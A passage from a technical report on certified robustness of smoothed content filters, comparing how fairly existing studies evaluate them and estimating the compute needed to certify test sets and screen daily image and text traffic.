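Test-set intervals also do not include the randomness of training. The smoothing paper's tables differ by up to 7.3 points in certified share for what appear to be identical settings, so the developer should train each version of the filter several times. The variation between runs should be reported separately, since a larger test set would not reduce it.

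### How close existing studies come

None of the cases meets all these conditions. Pfrommer and colleagues balanced the thresholds but compared different networks. Zhang and Evans kept the network fixed but gave no benign pass rates. Xin and colleagues used one network design for every method on CIFAR-10 and tried eleven weights for each reweighted baseline, so their comparison with those baselines is fairer than their comparison with MACER. The malware study by Herzog and colleagues controls best for architecture, but it reports F1 scores, from which the loss on benign inputs can't be determined.

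### Certifying a test set and filtering daily traffic

One-sided certification reduces a smoothed filter's computation only when a developer certifies a test set. Suppose the set has 1,000 harmful images and 9,000 benign ones, and certifying an image by smoothing takes 5.78 seconds, as in the cats-and-dogs test. On one graphics processor, certifying every image takes 16 hours, while certifying only the harmful ones takes 1.6 hours. The developer still needs the filter's verdicts on the benign images to calculate the pass rate. Getting those verdicts from 100 noisy copies per image adds about nine minutes.

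A smoothed filter that classifies 100 copies of each image needs about 16 processor-hours to handle a million images a day, whether its certificates are one-sided or symmetric. With 10,000 copies per image, it would need 67 processors running 24 hours a day. The feature-convex network would need less than half an hour a day on one processor for the same number of images.

Smoothed text detectors are much slower. At the earlier estimate of more than seven minutes per benign prompt, a service with a million benign prompts a day would need more than 5,000 processors. An operator could use a faster filter to decide which prompts get this check, but a harmful prompt that the faster filter passed would never reach the certified one, so the faster filter would need its own certificate to preserve the guarantee.

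Published computing times often combine several kinds of work. Xin and colleagues report that each experiment on the smaller datasets took less than a day on one A100 processor, and each ImageNet experiment took one to two days on four. Pfrommer and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments would take 0.08 processor-years, or about 29 processor-days. These totals help a researcher plan a replication, but an operator needs the time per input, measured on the same hardware for every filter and reported separately for benign and harmful inputs. If a filter stops as soon as it finds evidence of harm, an average over a test set with many harmful inputs would make it look faster than it is on ordinary traffic, where nearly every input is benign and has to go through the full check.
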